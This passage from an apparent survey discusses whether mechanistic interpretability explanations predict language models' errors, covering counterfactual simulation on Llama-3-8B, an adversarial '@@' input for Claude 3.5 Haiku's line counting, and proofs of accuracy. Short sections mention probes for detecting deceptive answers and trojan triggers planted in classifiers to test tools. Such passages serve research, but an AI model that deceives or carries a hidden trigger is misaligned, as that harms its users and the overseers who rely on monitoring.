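Evidence that predicts which rule a network follows may not help predict whether a particular answer is correct. Huang, Tao and colleagues tried to predict whether each answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct was correct in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). They expected the best evidence to come from the parts of the model that cause its correct answers on familiar prompts.

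One of their tasks is a version of the Mary-and-John task. Take a familiar prompt in which Anna and Tom are at work and Anna gives something away, so the answer is "Tom". Now take a new prompt with the names of Chinese poets, in which Li Bai and Du Fu are at work and Du Fu gives something away. The answer is "Li Bai". **Counterfactual simulation** judges the model's answer to the new prompt in five steps:

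1. Start with a known mechanism. The model works out whether the name that occurs only once came first or second, then outputs the name in that position.
2. Find where the model stores the position. A search on familiar prompts looks for directions in the model's activity that can be copied from one prompt to another, changing the answer as the mechanism implies. For this task, Huang and colleagues used 256 directions in layers 9 to 12.
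3. Run the new prompt and note the answer. "Li Bai" implies that the stored position should be "first".
4. Copy the stored position into several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. With "first" copied into it, the prompt about Anna and Tom should now produce "Anna".
5. Count how often the altered prompts give the implied name, or average the probability of that name. A high score predicts that the original answer was right.

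Suppose the model had wrongly answered "Du Fu" while storing "first". Since "Du Fu" corresponds to "second", we would expect the altered prompt to produce "Tom", but it would produce "Anna" instead. We could detect the error from the resulting low score.

The method misses an error when the position the model stores agrees with its wrong answer, as when it stores "second" and answers "Du Fu". Huang and colleagues also allow the position to come from the new prompt instead of the model's answer. This would catch such errors, but it amounts to knowing the right answer already.

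**Value probing** uses the same directions without the copying. Huang and colleagues train a simple classifier on familiar prompts to tell "first" from "second", then apply it to the model's activity on a new prompt. If the classifier is unsure, they predict an error. This takes less computation, but a model that clearly stores the wrong position would again get a high score.

### Five tasks and ten changes

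For each of five tasks, Huang and colleagues chose two changes that made the model less accurate without altering what it had to work out.

| Task | What the model must do | Changes, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Give the name that occurs once | Chinese names (98% to 83%); rephrased prompt (98% to 71%) |
| Prices | Say whether a price is within a range | Different currency symbol (96% to 91%); typos (96% to 80%) |
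| Cities | Name a city's country | Prompt in another language (90% to 86%); both worked examples from one country (90% to 78%) |
| Multiple choice | Pick the right option | "Alfa" and "Bravo" for A and B (65% to 60%); a misleading extra option (65% to 55%) |
| Harry Potter | Obey an instruction to hide its knowledge of the books | Longer passages (97% to 96%); rephrased prompt (97% to 92%) |

They compared their methods with two kinds of baseline. One was confidence, the average log-probability of the words in the answer. The other was a probe trained on right and wrong answers, which read the model's activity, usually at the end of the prompt, without regard to the mechanism.

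The measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC, or AUC for short). The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the score needed for acceptance falls. Guessing gives an area of 0.5, and ranking every right answer above every wrong one gives 1.

Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. For seven of the changes, the table compares it with that change's best baseline.

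| Change | Best baseline | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Different currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Cities, another language | 0.908 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities, examples from one country | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
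| Harry Potter, rephrased | 0.739 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

The exception in the table is the longer Harry Potter passages, where confidence was clearly better. Value probing beat every baseline on only four of the ten changes. The advantage was less consistent on familiar inputs. An ordinary probe did better than counterfactual simulation on prices (0.955 against 0.907) and Harry Potter (0.940 against 0.919), and confidence did slightly better on multiple choice. Huang and colleagues attribute the multiple-choice result to how little the known mechanism covers. Questions about law and algebra share a format, but the model presumably works out the answers differently.

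In the city task, confidence was worse at finding the model's errors when the inputs were less familiar, but counterfactual simulation was not. When both worked examples came from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and each method had an AUC of about 0.93. When both examples came from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of confidence fell to 0.74 at best, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

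Huang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the figures easy to compare but doesn't show how many false alarms there would be in practice. With a different currency symbol, only 9% of the model's answers were wrong. If the 9% of answers with the lowest scores were flagged, about 46% of the flagged answers would be wrong using counterfactual simulation, and 18% using the best baseline. This calculation assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. For Chinese names, it gives about 95% and 43%.

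The 95% would be far better than any forecast from the circuits in GPT-2 small, but the comparison isn't entirely fair because counterfactual simulation checks an answer the model has already given and doesn't describe which prompts are risky.

### When does it help to know the cause?

Using knowledge of the mechanism to place a simple probe raised its AUC in two cases but not in a third. With Chinese names, the probe had an AUC of 0.607 at the end of the prompt and 0.806 where the model stores the position. With a different currency symbol, moving the probe to the causal variables raised its AUC from 0.627 to 0.693. On the rephrased names task, though, a probe that read only activity outside the mechanism reached 0.749, while one that read the mechanism reached 0.665.

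Huang and colleagues also found that activity usually predicted errors better when copying it changed the model's answer more reliably. This pattern did not hold when copying worked almost perfectly. Some activity in earlier layers strongly affected the answer but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes that part correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

These results are consistent with those of Li and colleagues. A side effect of learning to nest can distinguish nesting networks from counting networks, even if it does nothing useful, because only the nesting networks have it. But to find a single model's errors, we need something that differs between its right and wrong answers. A step in the mechanism is a natural candidate, but only if the model tends to go wrong at that step.

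### Misleading a model that counts characters

The "@@" test in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* started instead from a mechanism and used it to choose an input that should disrupt it. Claude 3.5 Haiku receives tokens, which don't directly give the length of a line, so it has to count the characters.

In one example, lines can have at most 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the element were tin, the line would have 46 characters and the word would fit.

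According to the researchers, attention heads in the first two layers combine the lengths of the tokens into a running count, which the model represents as a point on a curve that twists through six dimensions. Other heads compare the count with the width of earlier lines and respond when the line is nearly full. Several respond at different distances from the end, so together they estimate the remaining space more precisely than any one head could. Later layers compare that space with the length of the next word. When the researchers replaced the six-dimensional representation of the count with the one for a different length, the model's line-break decision changed to match.

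Some of these heads attend to "@@" in code, so the researchers inserted it into the sentence about aluminum, where the model had given the line break a probability of 0.79. They tried 180 strings there, and with most of them a line break remained the most likely continuation. The exceptions included "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||". Half of the strings repeated a single character, but these were no more disruptive than the rest, so repetition doesn't explain why "@@" changed the prediction.

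A second test makes confusion a less likely explanation. The researchers asked the model directly which of two lines was shorter, with "@@" inserted in one of them. The model's choice shifted towards the line with "@@", unless the text after the "@@" was longer than the whole other line. A model that measured the line from the "@@" instead of from its beginning would behave this way. The result didn't depend on the order of the choices.

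The mechanism also suggests where ordinary errors should occur. Simple classifiers that read the character count from the model's early activity were typically off by about five characters. If the model's own estimate remains that rough, the model should make most of its mistakes when the next word barely fits or is slightly too long, but the published tests don't check this.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a later study of a language model on the same task, suggests that such a forecast would miss some of the worst errors. It reports many line breaks that come 40 to more than 100 characters too early, which a small counting error can't explain. The helix-shaped curve that the study uses to describe the model's character count accounts for 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. An explanation that works well on lines of ordinary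 length may therefore be of little use for long ones.

### Swapping a label

In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations by finding an input on which the explanations predict different errors. They trained a small transformer to continue several series whose segments are interleaved. Each series has a fixed hidden rule that turns one entry, a list of five numbers, into the next. Each segment begins with a label that identifies its series, and when a label appears again, the series resumes where it stopped.

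The model might continue a resumed series in either of two ways:

- It uses the label to recall which series this is, then continues that series.
- It ignores the label, waits for an entry, and works out which earlier series that entry could belong to.

Daniels and colleagues gave the model segments of several series, then resumed one series under another's label. The false label should make the model continue the wrong series if it relies on labels, but should make no difference if it relies on the entries.

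Both predictions were partly right. The error on the first entry rose sharply late in training, at the stage when it normally falls sharply. From the second entry on, the errors were almost the same as with the correct label. The model evidently uses the label for the first entry, when it has no earlier entries to use, and then relies mostly on the entries it has seen.

The label explanation correctly predicted that the model's first answer would be wrong, and it also implies how large the error should be. A model that answered with five zeros would have an average squared error of about 1, and one that confidently continued an unrelated series would have an error of about 2. Daniels and colleagues infer from the rise in error that the label misled the model. Comparing the model's answer with the next entry of the wrongly labelled series would have tested this directly.

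They then made the next entry the same in all the earlier series, so the first entry after the label no longer showed which series had resumed. The label still identified the series, but the model could hardly use it. With two earlier series, its error on the second entry after the label was close to 1, compared with about 0.01 normally.

The researchers also resumed an old series under a label the model had not seen before. For much of training, the model ignored this label after the first entry and continued the series correctly. But late in training it began to treat the resumed series as a new one, and its errors rose, so the label does have some influence on later entries. In a fourth test, the researchers put an old label in front of a new series. From the second entry on, the model did as well as with a correct label.

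Daniels and colleagues looked for circuits only after these tests. They found one with 200 connections for the first entry and one with 40 for the second, with no connections in common. The first entry's circuit had an average squared error of 0.01 on the first entry and 0.64 on the second, while the second entry's circuit had 0.32 on the first and 0.02 on the second. This supports the idea of two mechanisms, although the circuits come from an earlier training run and a single arrangement of series.

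They also tested saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, a much larger language model, on English-to-Spanish translation. The prompts contained two examples with the arbitrary labels "X:" and "Y:". Accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped at around 50,000 training steps, while accuracy on the second token was higher and improved more gradually. The gap disappeared when the labels named the languages. So during part of its training, a model can continue a task correctly but fail to start it when the labels don't identify the task.

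### What did the researchers know in advance?

The four studies made different kinds of forecast and needed different information to make them.

| Study | What it forecast | Basis of the forecast | Labelled data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket networks | Which rule a whole network tends to follow | Attention on familiar strings | None for the head rule; the behaviour of 150 other networks for the fitted predictors |
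| Llama's answers | Whether each answer is right | A mechanism found on familiar prompts | 1,024 right answers for most tasks, plus right and wrong ones for choosing settings |
| Line breaks | That a particular string will cause a failure | What the counting heads attend to in code | None |
| Resumed series | Which entries the model will get wrong after a label swap | Two hypotheses about how it recalls a series | None |

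For Llama, Huang and colleagues fixed the method on familiar prompts, then scored answers that had played no part in choosing it. This comes closest of the four to forecasting individual errors. They had picked the kinds of change because accuracy dropped, but a drop in accuracy doesn't show which answers are wrong. Counterfactual simulation learns only from right answers, which is useful when errors are scarce, but the researchers still used some known errors to choose settings such as the layer.

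The hypotheses about resumed series also implied clear results in advance, but they came from thinking about the task, not from looking inside the model. The "@@" case was a real prediction from the mechanism, but it covered only one string. The other disruptive strings were found by trying 180 strings. The bracket forecast is harder to classify. The rule for spotting a hierarchical head uses only familiar strings, but nothing indicates that Li and colleagues chose it before they knew how the networks behaved on new ones. In the question-forming networks, at least, the link with behaviour held across a wide range of thresholds.

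### Larger models

Huang and colleagues tried counterfactual simulation on one larger model, Llama-2 with 13 billion parameters. On familiar city prompts, the method's AUC was 0.877, compared with 0.649 for confidence. They did not run it on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation required.

In language models, a detector trained on one kind of example can do much worse on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains probes to detect deceptive answers. Three of its five probes had an AUC of 1.000 on familiar data, but the best result on two unfamiliar sets combined was 0.722. The best probe reached 0.992 on one of these sets, where instructions earlier in the prompt determine whether an answer is deceptive, as in the training data. On the other set, where the content of the answer matters, the best probe reached only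 0.706. The probes seem to have learned to recognise a kind of instruction more than deception in general.

Some of what probes find may also be available in the model's output. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) demonstrates this with a model that said "yes" to every question. Adjusting a single threshold on the model's scores made it right 81% of the time.

A forecaster can also learn to predict a model's behavior from what the model writes. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a forecaster to read a model's single attempt at a problem and predict whether the model would give the same answer again and how it would respond to altered versions of the problem. Unlike a mechanistic forecast, this doesn't require an explanation of how the model works.

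The most direct follow-up on large models is a competition described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026). Entrants predict whether a model that has solved an olympiad-level mathematics problem will also solve altered versions of it. In one problem, the model must find a length given the three sides of a triangle. The organisers have written the solution as a short program, so they can change the sides and compute the new answer automatically. They planned to use about 180 problems and at least eight strong models, keeping 30 problems private for the final test.

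In a trial with an eight-billion-parameter model, a probe of the model's activity was right 58% of the time, and a predictor based on the model's uncertainty while it reasoned was right 69% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. The results varied enough between test samples that it isn't certain which of the two is better. The organisers scheduled the final results for December 2026. The rules allow entrants to use output probabilities as well as weights and activity, so a winning entry might not explain how the models solve the problems.

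## Is error prediction a good test of an explanation?

Error prediction is a good way to tell whether an explanation describes the network or only the task the network performs. Researchers also need experiments that change the network, because error prediction can't reliably show whether the explanation has found the cause of the errors.

Suppose a network is wrong on 1% of inputs. One explanation identifies ten inputs and predicts a 50% chance of error on each. A rival explanation, that the network does the task properly with occasional slips, predicts a 1% chance of error on every input. An error on one of the ten inputs is 50 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second, while a right answer is about half as likely. If the network gets five of the ten wrong, the evidence favours the first explanation by roughly ten million to one. On all the other inputs, a right answer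 is likely under both explanations, so each one hardly changes the odds.

### The case for demanding predictions

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that researchers were accepting explanations because they looked convincing. One of their main examples is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's answer. When researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, many methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that doesn't use the network. In two other studies, people saw saliency maps and tried to predict a network's answers. The maps didn't help in one study and helped only slightly in the other.

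Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis. They start with a claim that no result could refute, that neurons which respond to particular features are "the foundation" of how networks work. In the strongest version, removing neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, in proportion to how selectively the neurons respond to curves. This version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network spreads each feature over many neurons, and the result that would favour it. The strongest version in effect predicts the errors of a damaged network, because it identifies the pictures that the network should start getting wrong.

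Lee and colleagues want predictions because engineers must decide whether a network needs fixing. They imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose masculine words in Spanish. In the training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, so the neuron could be responding to either property. Experiments on similar sentences can't distinguish the two explanations, but the explanations imply different mistakes. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model should wrongly use masculine words for a female doctor. If the neuron responds to men, the model shouldn't make this mistake, and the neuron has no bias to fix.

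Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods for prediction, and none gets a clear yes. Sparse autoencoders and probes get a "maybe". Attention maps get a no, and so do concept bottleneck models, which base their answers on concepts that experts have labelled.

Casper counts prediction as one of three ways to evaluate an interpretability tool:

- Use it to make new predictions about how a system will handle interesting inputs.
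- Use it to control the system by changing its weights.
- Use it to replace the system with a simpler, reverse-engineered one.

An explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another. Casper set the number puzzle as a test of the third kind, but someone who recovered his labelling program would have predicted none of the challenge transformer's errors.

For the first kind of test, Casper has worked with trojans, which are weaknesses that someone plants in a network so that a particular trigger causes a particular wrong answer. They are convenient because the experimenters know where the errors are. In one test with 12 trojans in image classifiers, people using the best tool picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

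Philosophers have long disagreed about whether predicting a new fact supports a theory more than fitting a known one. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell thought it did, but John Stuart Mill disagreed. A common compromise is that the order matters only because people can adjust a theory to fit facts they already know. On this view, errors that had no influence on an explanation are a fair test of it, even if someone recorded them years earlier. But proving that known errors had no influence is hard, so predicting errors in advance is more convincing.

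### A forecast can succeed without finding the cause

A successful prediction is not enough to establish a mechanism. The object "the keys" predicts many of GPT-2 small's failures on the Mary-and-John task without explaining them, and some attention heads in the bracket networks predict a rule even though they work against it.

The remedy is to also predict what will happen when researchers change the part of the network that supposedly causes the errors. If the explanation is right, the predicted errors should disappear or move, and the network's other answers should mostly stay the same. A feature that merely correlates with the errors should fail this test, as the "cryptographic keys" feature did in GPT-2 small.

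### Errors that look like noise

Perhaps some errors have no short explanation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They could explain the main pattern in the networks' attention, but what remained looked like noise. They suspect there is often no short, understandable account of how such remainders combine across a network. If the remainders cause an error, we can't use a compact explanation to predict it with certainty.

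The explanation can still give a probability of error. Suppose it predicts a margin of 0.3 for a group of inputs, and the leftover noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The noise should then push the margin below zero, causing an error, on about 27% of these inputs. If the network is wrong on 5% of them, or on 60%, the explanation's estimate of either the margin or the noise is wrong.

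Marking the whole group would have a precision of only 27%, and an explanation that treats the rest of the network as noise can't do better on this group. But the network's actual score gap already includes the effect of that noise, so the simple forecast that marks the narrowest gaps has an advantage over any compact explanation. Losing to that forecast doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong. It would be fairer to test whether the explanation helps find errors among inputs with equally wide gaps.

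### Explanations that cover only success

A researcher who wants to explain how a network gets its right answers may consider its errors irrelevant. Explaining only the right answers is a reasonable aim, and it suits the hand-built Mary-and-John circuit, which reproduces nearly all of GPT-2 small's right answers but few of its wrong ones.

It is hard to know when such an explanation applies. The explanation needs a condition that people can check from the input or the network's activity, because someone who doesn't already have the right answer can't tell whether the network is right. Any such condition also implies something about where the errors are. Huang and colleagues' counterfactual simulation uses such a condition by checking whether Llama's answer came from the known mechanism.

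### Why not just run the network?

Running a network on an input usually takes less work than forecasting its answer from an explanation. But we can't tell whether that answer is wrong unless we know the right one. A forecast for a whole region of inputs can also cover far more inputs than anyone could run. Gross and colleagues' networks take four numbers as input, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs, and checking them all takes around 140 trillion arithmetic operations per network. With ten numbers, there would be about 10¹⁸ possible inputs.

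Their explanation of these networks is that a single attention head attends about 3.4 times as much to any number as to the number just below it, then copies what it attends to. Copying is reliable for numbers above about 6 but not always for smaller ones. The explanation therefore predicts that errors are likely in the region where none of the four numbers is above 6.

There are 7⁴ = 2,401 such inputs. The networks are wrong on 0.08% of all inputs on average, or about 13,400, so even if a typical network got every input in this region wrong, the region would contain less than a fifth of its errors.

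The attention pattern suggests another region where errors are likely. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the head's attention to 40 is 3.4 times its attention to each 39. The largest number therefore gets only 3.4/6.4, or 53%, of the attention, so 40 and 39 have almost equal support. This second forecast is an inference from the published explanation. A full check already runs the network on every input, so counting the errors in each region would be easy.

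### Forecasting errors from the training task

Some successful forecasts need no knowledge of a network's internals. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of text from the internet. They reasoned that the models would do better when the task is common, and that a likely input and a likely right answer would each help too. They expected this even on tasks with one definite answer, where likelihood ought not to matter.

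They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks and found the effects they expected. These are some of the results for GPT-4:

| Task | Likely or common version | Unlikely or rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a simple cipher | 51% right when the answer is a likely sentence | 13% when it is an unlikely string of words |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% when the answer is a likely sentence | 53% when it is unlikely |
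| Encode a sentence in a cipher | 21% when the input is likely | 11% when it is unlikely |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% for the most common variant | 23% for a rare one |

Some individual mistakes are revealing. One cipher shifts each letter by 12 places, a shift over 100 times rarer on the internet than a shift of 13. When GPT-4 was asked to decode an ordinary sentence about something not being planned from the beginning, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The answer was wrong but fluent, much as we would expect from a system that learned to produce likely text.

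We can score this theory the same way as a mechanistic forecast. Suppose half the decoding questions have likely answers and half have unlikely ones. GPT-4 would be wrong on 68% of them. Predicting an error on every question with an unlikely answer would have a precision of 87% and would catch 64% of the errors.

The theory also held for a model trained differently. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. With equal numbers of questions from these two groups, predicting an error on every question with an unlikely answer would be right 53% of the time and would catch 87% of the errors. o1-preview made fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but a larger share of them were on questions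 where the theory predicted mistakes.

The effect of task frequency became harder to see with o1-preview, which did about equally well on common and rare versions of the original tests, partly because it got nearly everything right. McCoy and colleagues then gave it lists of words that all began with "i", which are harder to sort, and it sorted them much better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, although its accuracy was 99.9% with second letters and 100% with first letters. Today's models are much stronger, and nobody seems to have published repeats of these tests on models from 2025 or 2026.

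Some other forecasts are about individual answers. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) aims to predict how a model will perform on each example without access to its weights or activity, so that users can decide when to trust it.

Forecasts like these seriously challenge mechanistic explanations, because if a theory based on the training task predicts the same errors, the errors give us no reason to believe the mechanistic explanation. But the training task can't account for differences between networks that share it. Li and colleagues' bracket networks all learned from the same kind of data, but some learned to count and others to track nesting. A trojan is an even clearer case, because nothing about the ordinary task suggests what its trigger might be. Casper argues that testing from the outside is very unlikely to reveal such a failure before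 someone uses the trigger.

### What causal scrubbing would catch

Causal scrubbing catches explanations that wrongly treat two activations as interchangeable, but its average score can hide rare errors.

Causal scrubbing also fails to separate some explanations that describe different steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) discusses such a case. Suppose a component stores 1/*x*, where *x* is a positive number, and an explanation wrongly claims it stores *x*. Causal scrubbing swaps the component's activity only between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent, here those with the same *x*. These inputs also have the same 1/*x*, so the swap changes nothing and the wrong explanation passes.

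Predicting errors wouldn't reveal this mistake either, because two explanations that predict the same output for every input also predict the same errors, even if they describe different steps.

### Replacing the network with a simpler program

Palumbo and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a program and comparing it with the network step by step. They check whether the program's intermediate results match the network's, and whether replacing part of the network with the matching part of the program changes the final answer. They run both checks on each step alone and on all the steps up to that point, because small discrepancies can add up.

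They applied these tests to a transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. An example is "(A or B) and (not B or C)", which is true if A is true and B is false. Each formula they used has ten such clauses and up to five variables, so there are at most 32 ways to assign true or false to the variables. The network is right on 99.76% of test formulas.

According to Palumbo and colleagues, the first layer reads the clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons test different assignments, and the network outputs "yes" if any of them responds strongly enough. They wrote two versions of the program. In the simpler one, each neuron responds if any assignment on its list makes the formula true. The other uses small decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less likely to respond.

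| Version | Wrong about the neurons' state | Final answer differs from the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler lists | up to 30.9% of formulas | up to 0.29% |
| Decision trees | up to 18.2% | up to 1.28% |

The decision trees describe the inside of the network better, but the simpler lists match its answers better, possibly because the program that uses them is closer to a perfect solver. A perfect solver would disagree with the network only where the network is wrong, which is on about 0.24% of formulas. It would match the network's answers as well as the simpler program does, without containing any information about the network.

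Error agreement would help settle this. If the simpler program reproduced every error, its forecast would have a precision of at least about 45%, using the formula *e* / (*e* + *d*). If the program is only solving the task, it will reproduce almost none of them. A test set of 80,000 formulas would contain roughly 190 errors at an error rate of 0.24%, which is plenty for the comparison.

Checking the intermediate steps provides information that error agreement can't. It revealed a large difference between two programs that each match the network on nearly 99% or more of formulas. It can also detect the confusion between *x* and 1/*x* if researchers allow only simple translations between the network's activity and the program's symbols, because a more complex translation can do the missing calculation itself.

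### Proofs of accuracy

A proof of accuracy guarantees that a network is right on at least a certain fraction of inputs. The longest proof runs the network on every input. Gross and colleagues used their explanation to shorten the proof, assuming the worst about everything they couldn't explain. A better explanation leaves less to this assumption.

For example, one of their proofs relies on the fact that the network is right on 5, 9, 2, 7 if it is right on certain simpler sequences, such as 5, 9, 5, 7 and 2, 9, 2, 7. The simpler sequences keep its largest and last numbers and use only one other number. There are far fewer of them to check, and the result covers all the rest.

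A guarantee of this kind limits the number of errors but doesn't have to say where they are. These particular proofs do reveal something about that, because they certify groups of sequences as correct. Every error must be among the sequences that a proof fails to certify. We can therefore treat those sequences as an error forecast, using the average accuracy of 99.92%:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Sequences left uncertified | Errors among them |
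|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 0.08% | 100% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 34 million | 95.3% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 29.8% | 0.3% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its forecast is guaranteed to include every error, but more than 98% of its warnings are false alarms. A forecast from a typical circuit has better precision but misses most of the errors.

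The table also shows the tradeoff between a strong guarantee and a short proof, which *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes. A weak guarantee could mean that the explanation is bad, or only that the proof is very short. Gross and colleagues found that among some proofs of equal length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that the explanation described more accurately. This makes proofs a useful way to grade an explanation, though the grade depends on worst cases that may never occur.

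Those worst cases become a serious problem in deeper networks. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to derive proofs automatically from a crosscoder, which describes activity in many layers with one shared list of features. At each layer, the proof multiplies the possible error so far by the most the layer could enlarge it, then adds any new error. If each of ten layers could double the error, a possible error of 0.01 at the start would grow to more than 10, even if no layer added new error.

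The method gives meaningful guarantees for single MLP layers in a small language model, but not yet for the whole model. The guarantees are loose partly because several features affect the same neuron at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the largest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 80%, but the crosscoder's error in reproducing the network's activity rose by about 20%.

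### A protocol for testing error forecasts

The following procedure would let researchers compare explanations of the same network fairly:

1. **Fix the forecast.** Publish the explanation as a program or rule that anyone can apply, with a list of marked inputs or a probability of error for each input. Decide on the scoring method at the same time.
2. **Use fresh inputs.** Exclude every input that helped to produce the explanation. Include enough new ones to expect at least 100 errors, which means 10,000 inputs if the network is wrong 1% of the time. If the forecast catches half of 100 errors, the margin of uncertainty on that figure is about ten percentage points either way.
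3. **Run the simple forecasts too.** Mark the same number of inputs by the narrowest gap between the top two scores, then by the lowest confidence. Add any forecast that follows from the task or the training data alone.
4. **Report both agreement figures.** Give correct agreement and error agreement separately, along with the precision and recall of the forecast. If there are more than two possible answers, also report how often the explanation predicts some error but gets the particular wrong answer wrong.
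5. **Compare inputs with similar score gaps.** If the explanation still separates errors from right answers, it contains something that the gap doesn't.
6. **Change the supposed cause.** Say in advance which errors should disappear when researchers alter that part of the network, then alter it. Do the same to a random part of similar size.
7. **Repeat on a new kind of input.** Keep the explanation as it is, and report these results separately.

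The challenge transformer would be a good place to start, but researchers already know its errors. Someone could train a new copy from a different random initialization, on a different half of the pairs, and hide its answers to the other half. Researchers would then work out an explanation from the weights and the training pairs. If the new copy is about as accurate as the old one, it should make around 170 errors on that other half, so they could mark the 170 pairs they expect it to get wrong.

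The simple forecasts would mark the 170 hidden pairs with the narrowest score gaps and the 170 closest to a switch between labels. If the explanation is that errors come from a noisy representation of *y*, as in Goldstein's, researchers could then replace that representation with a cleaner one. Most of the marked errors should disappear, and more of them should disappear than after an equally large change elsewhere in the network.
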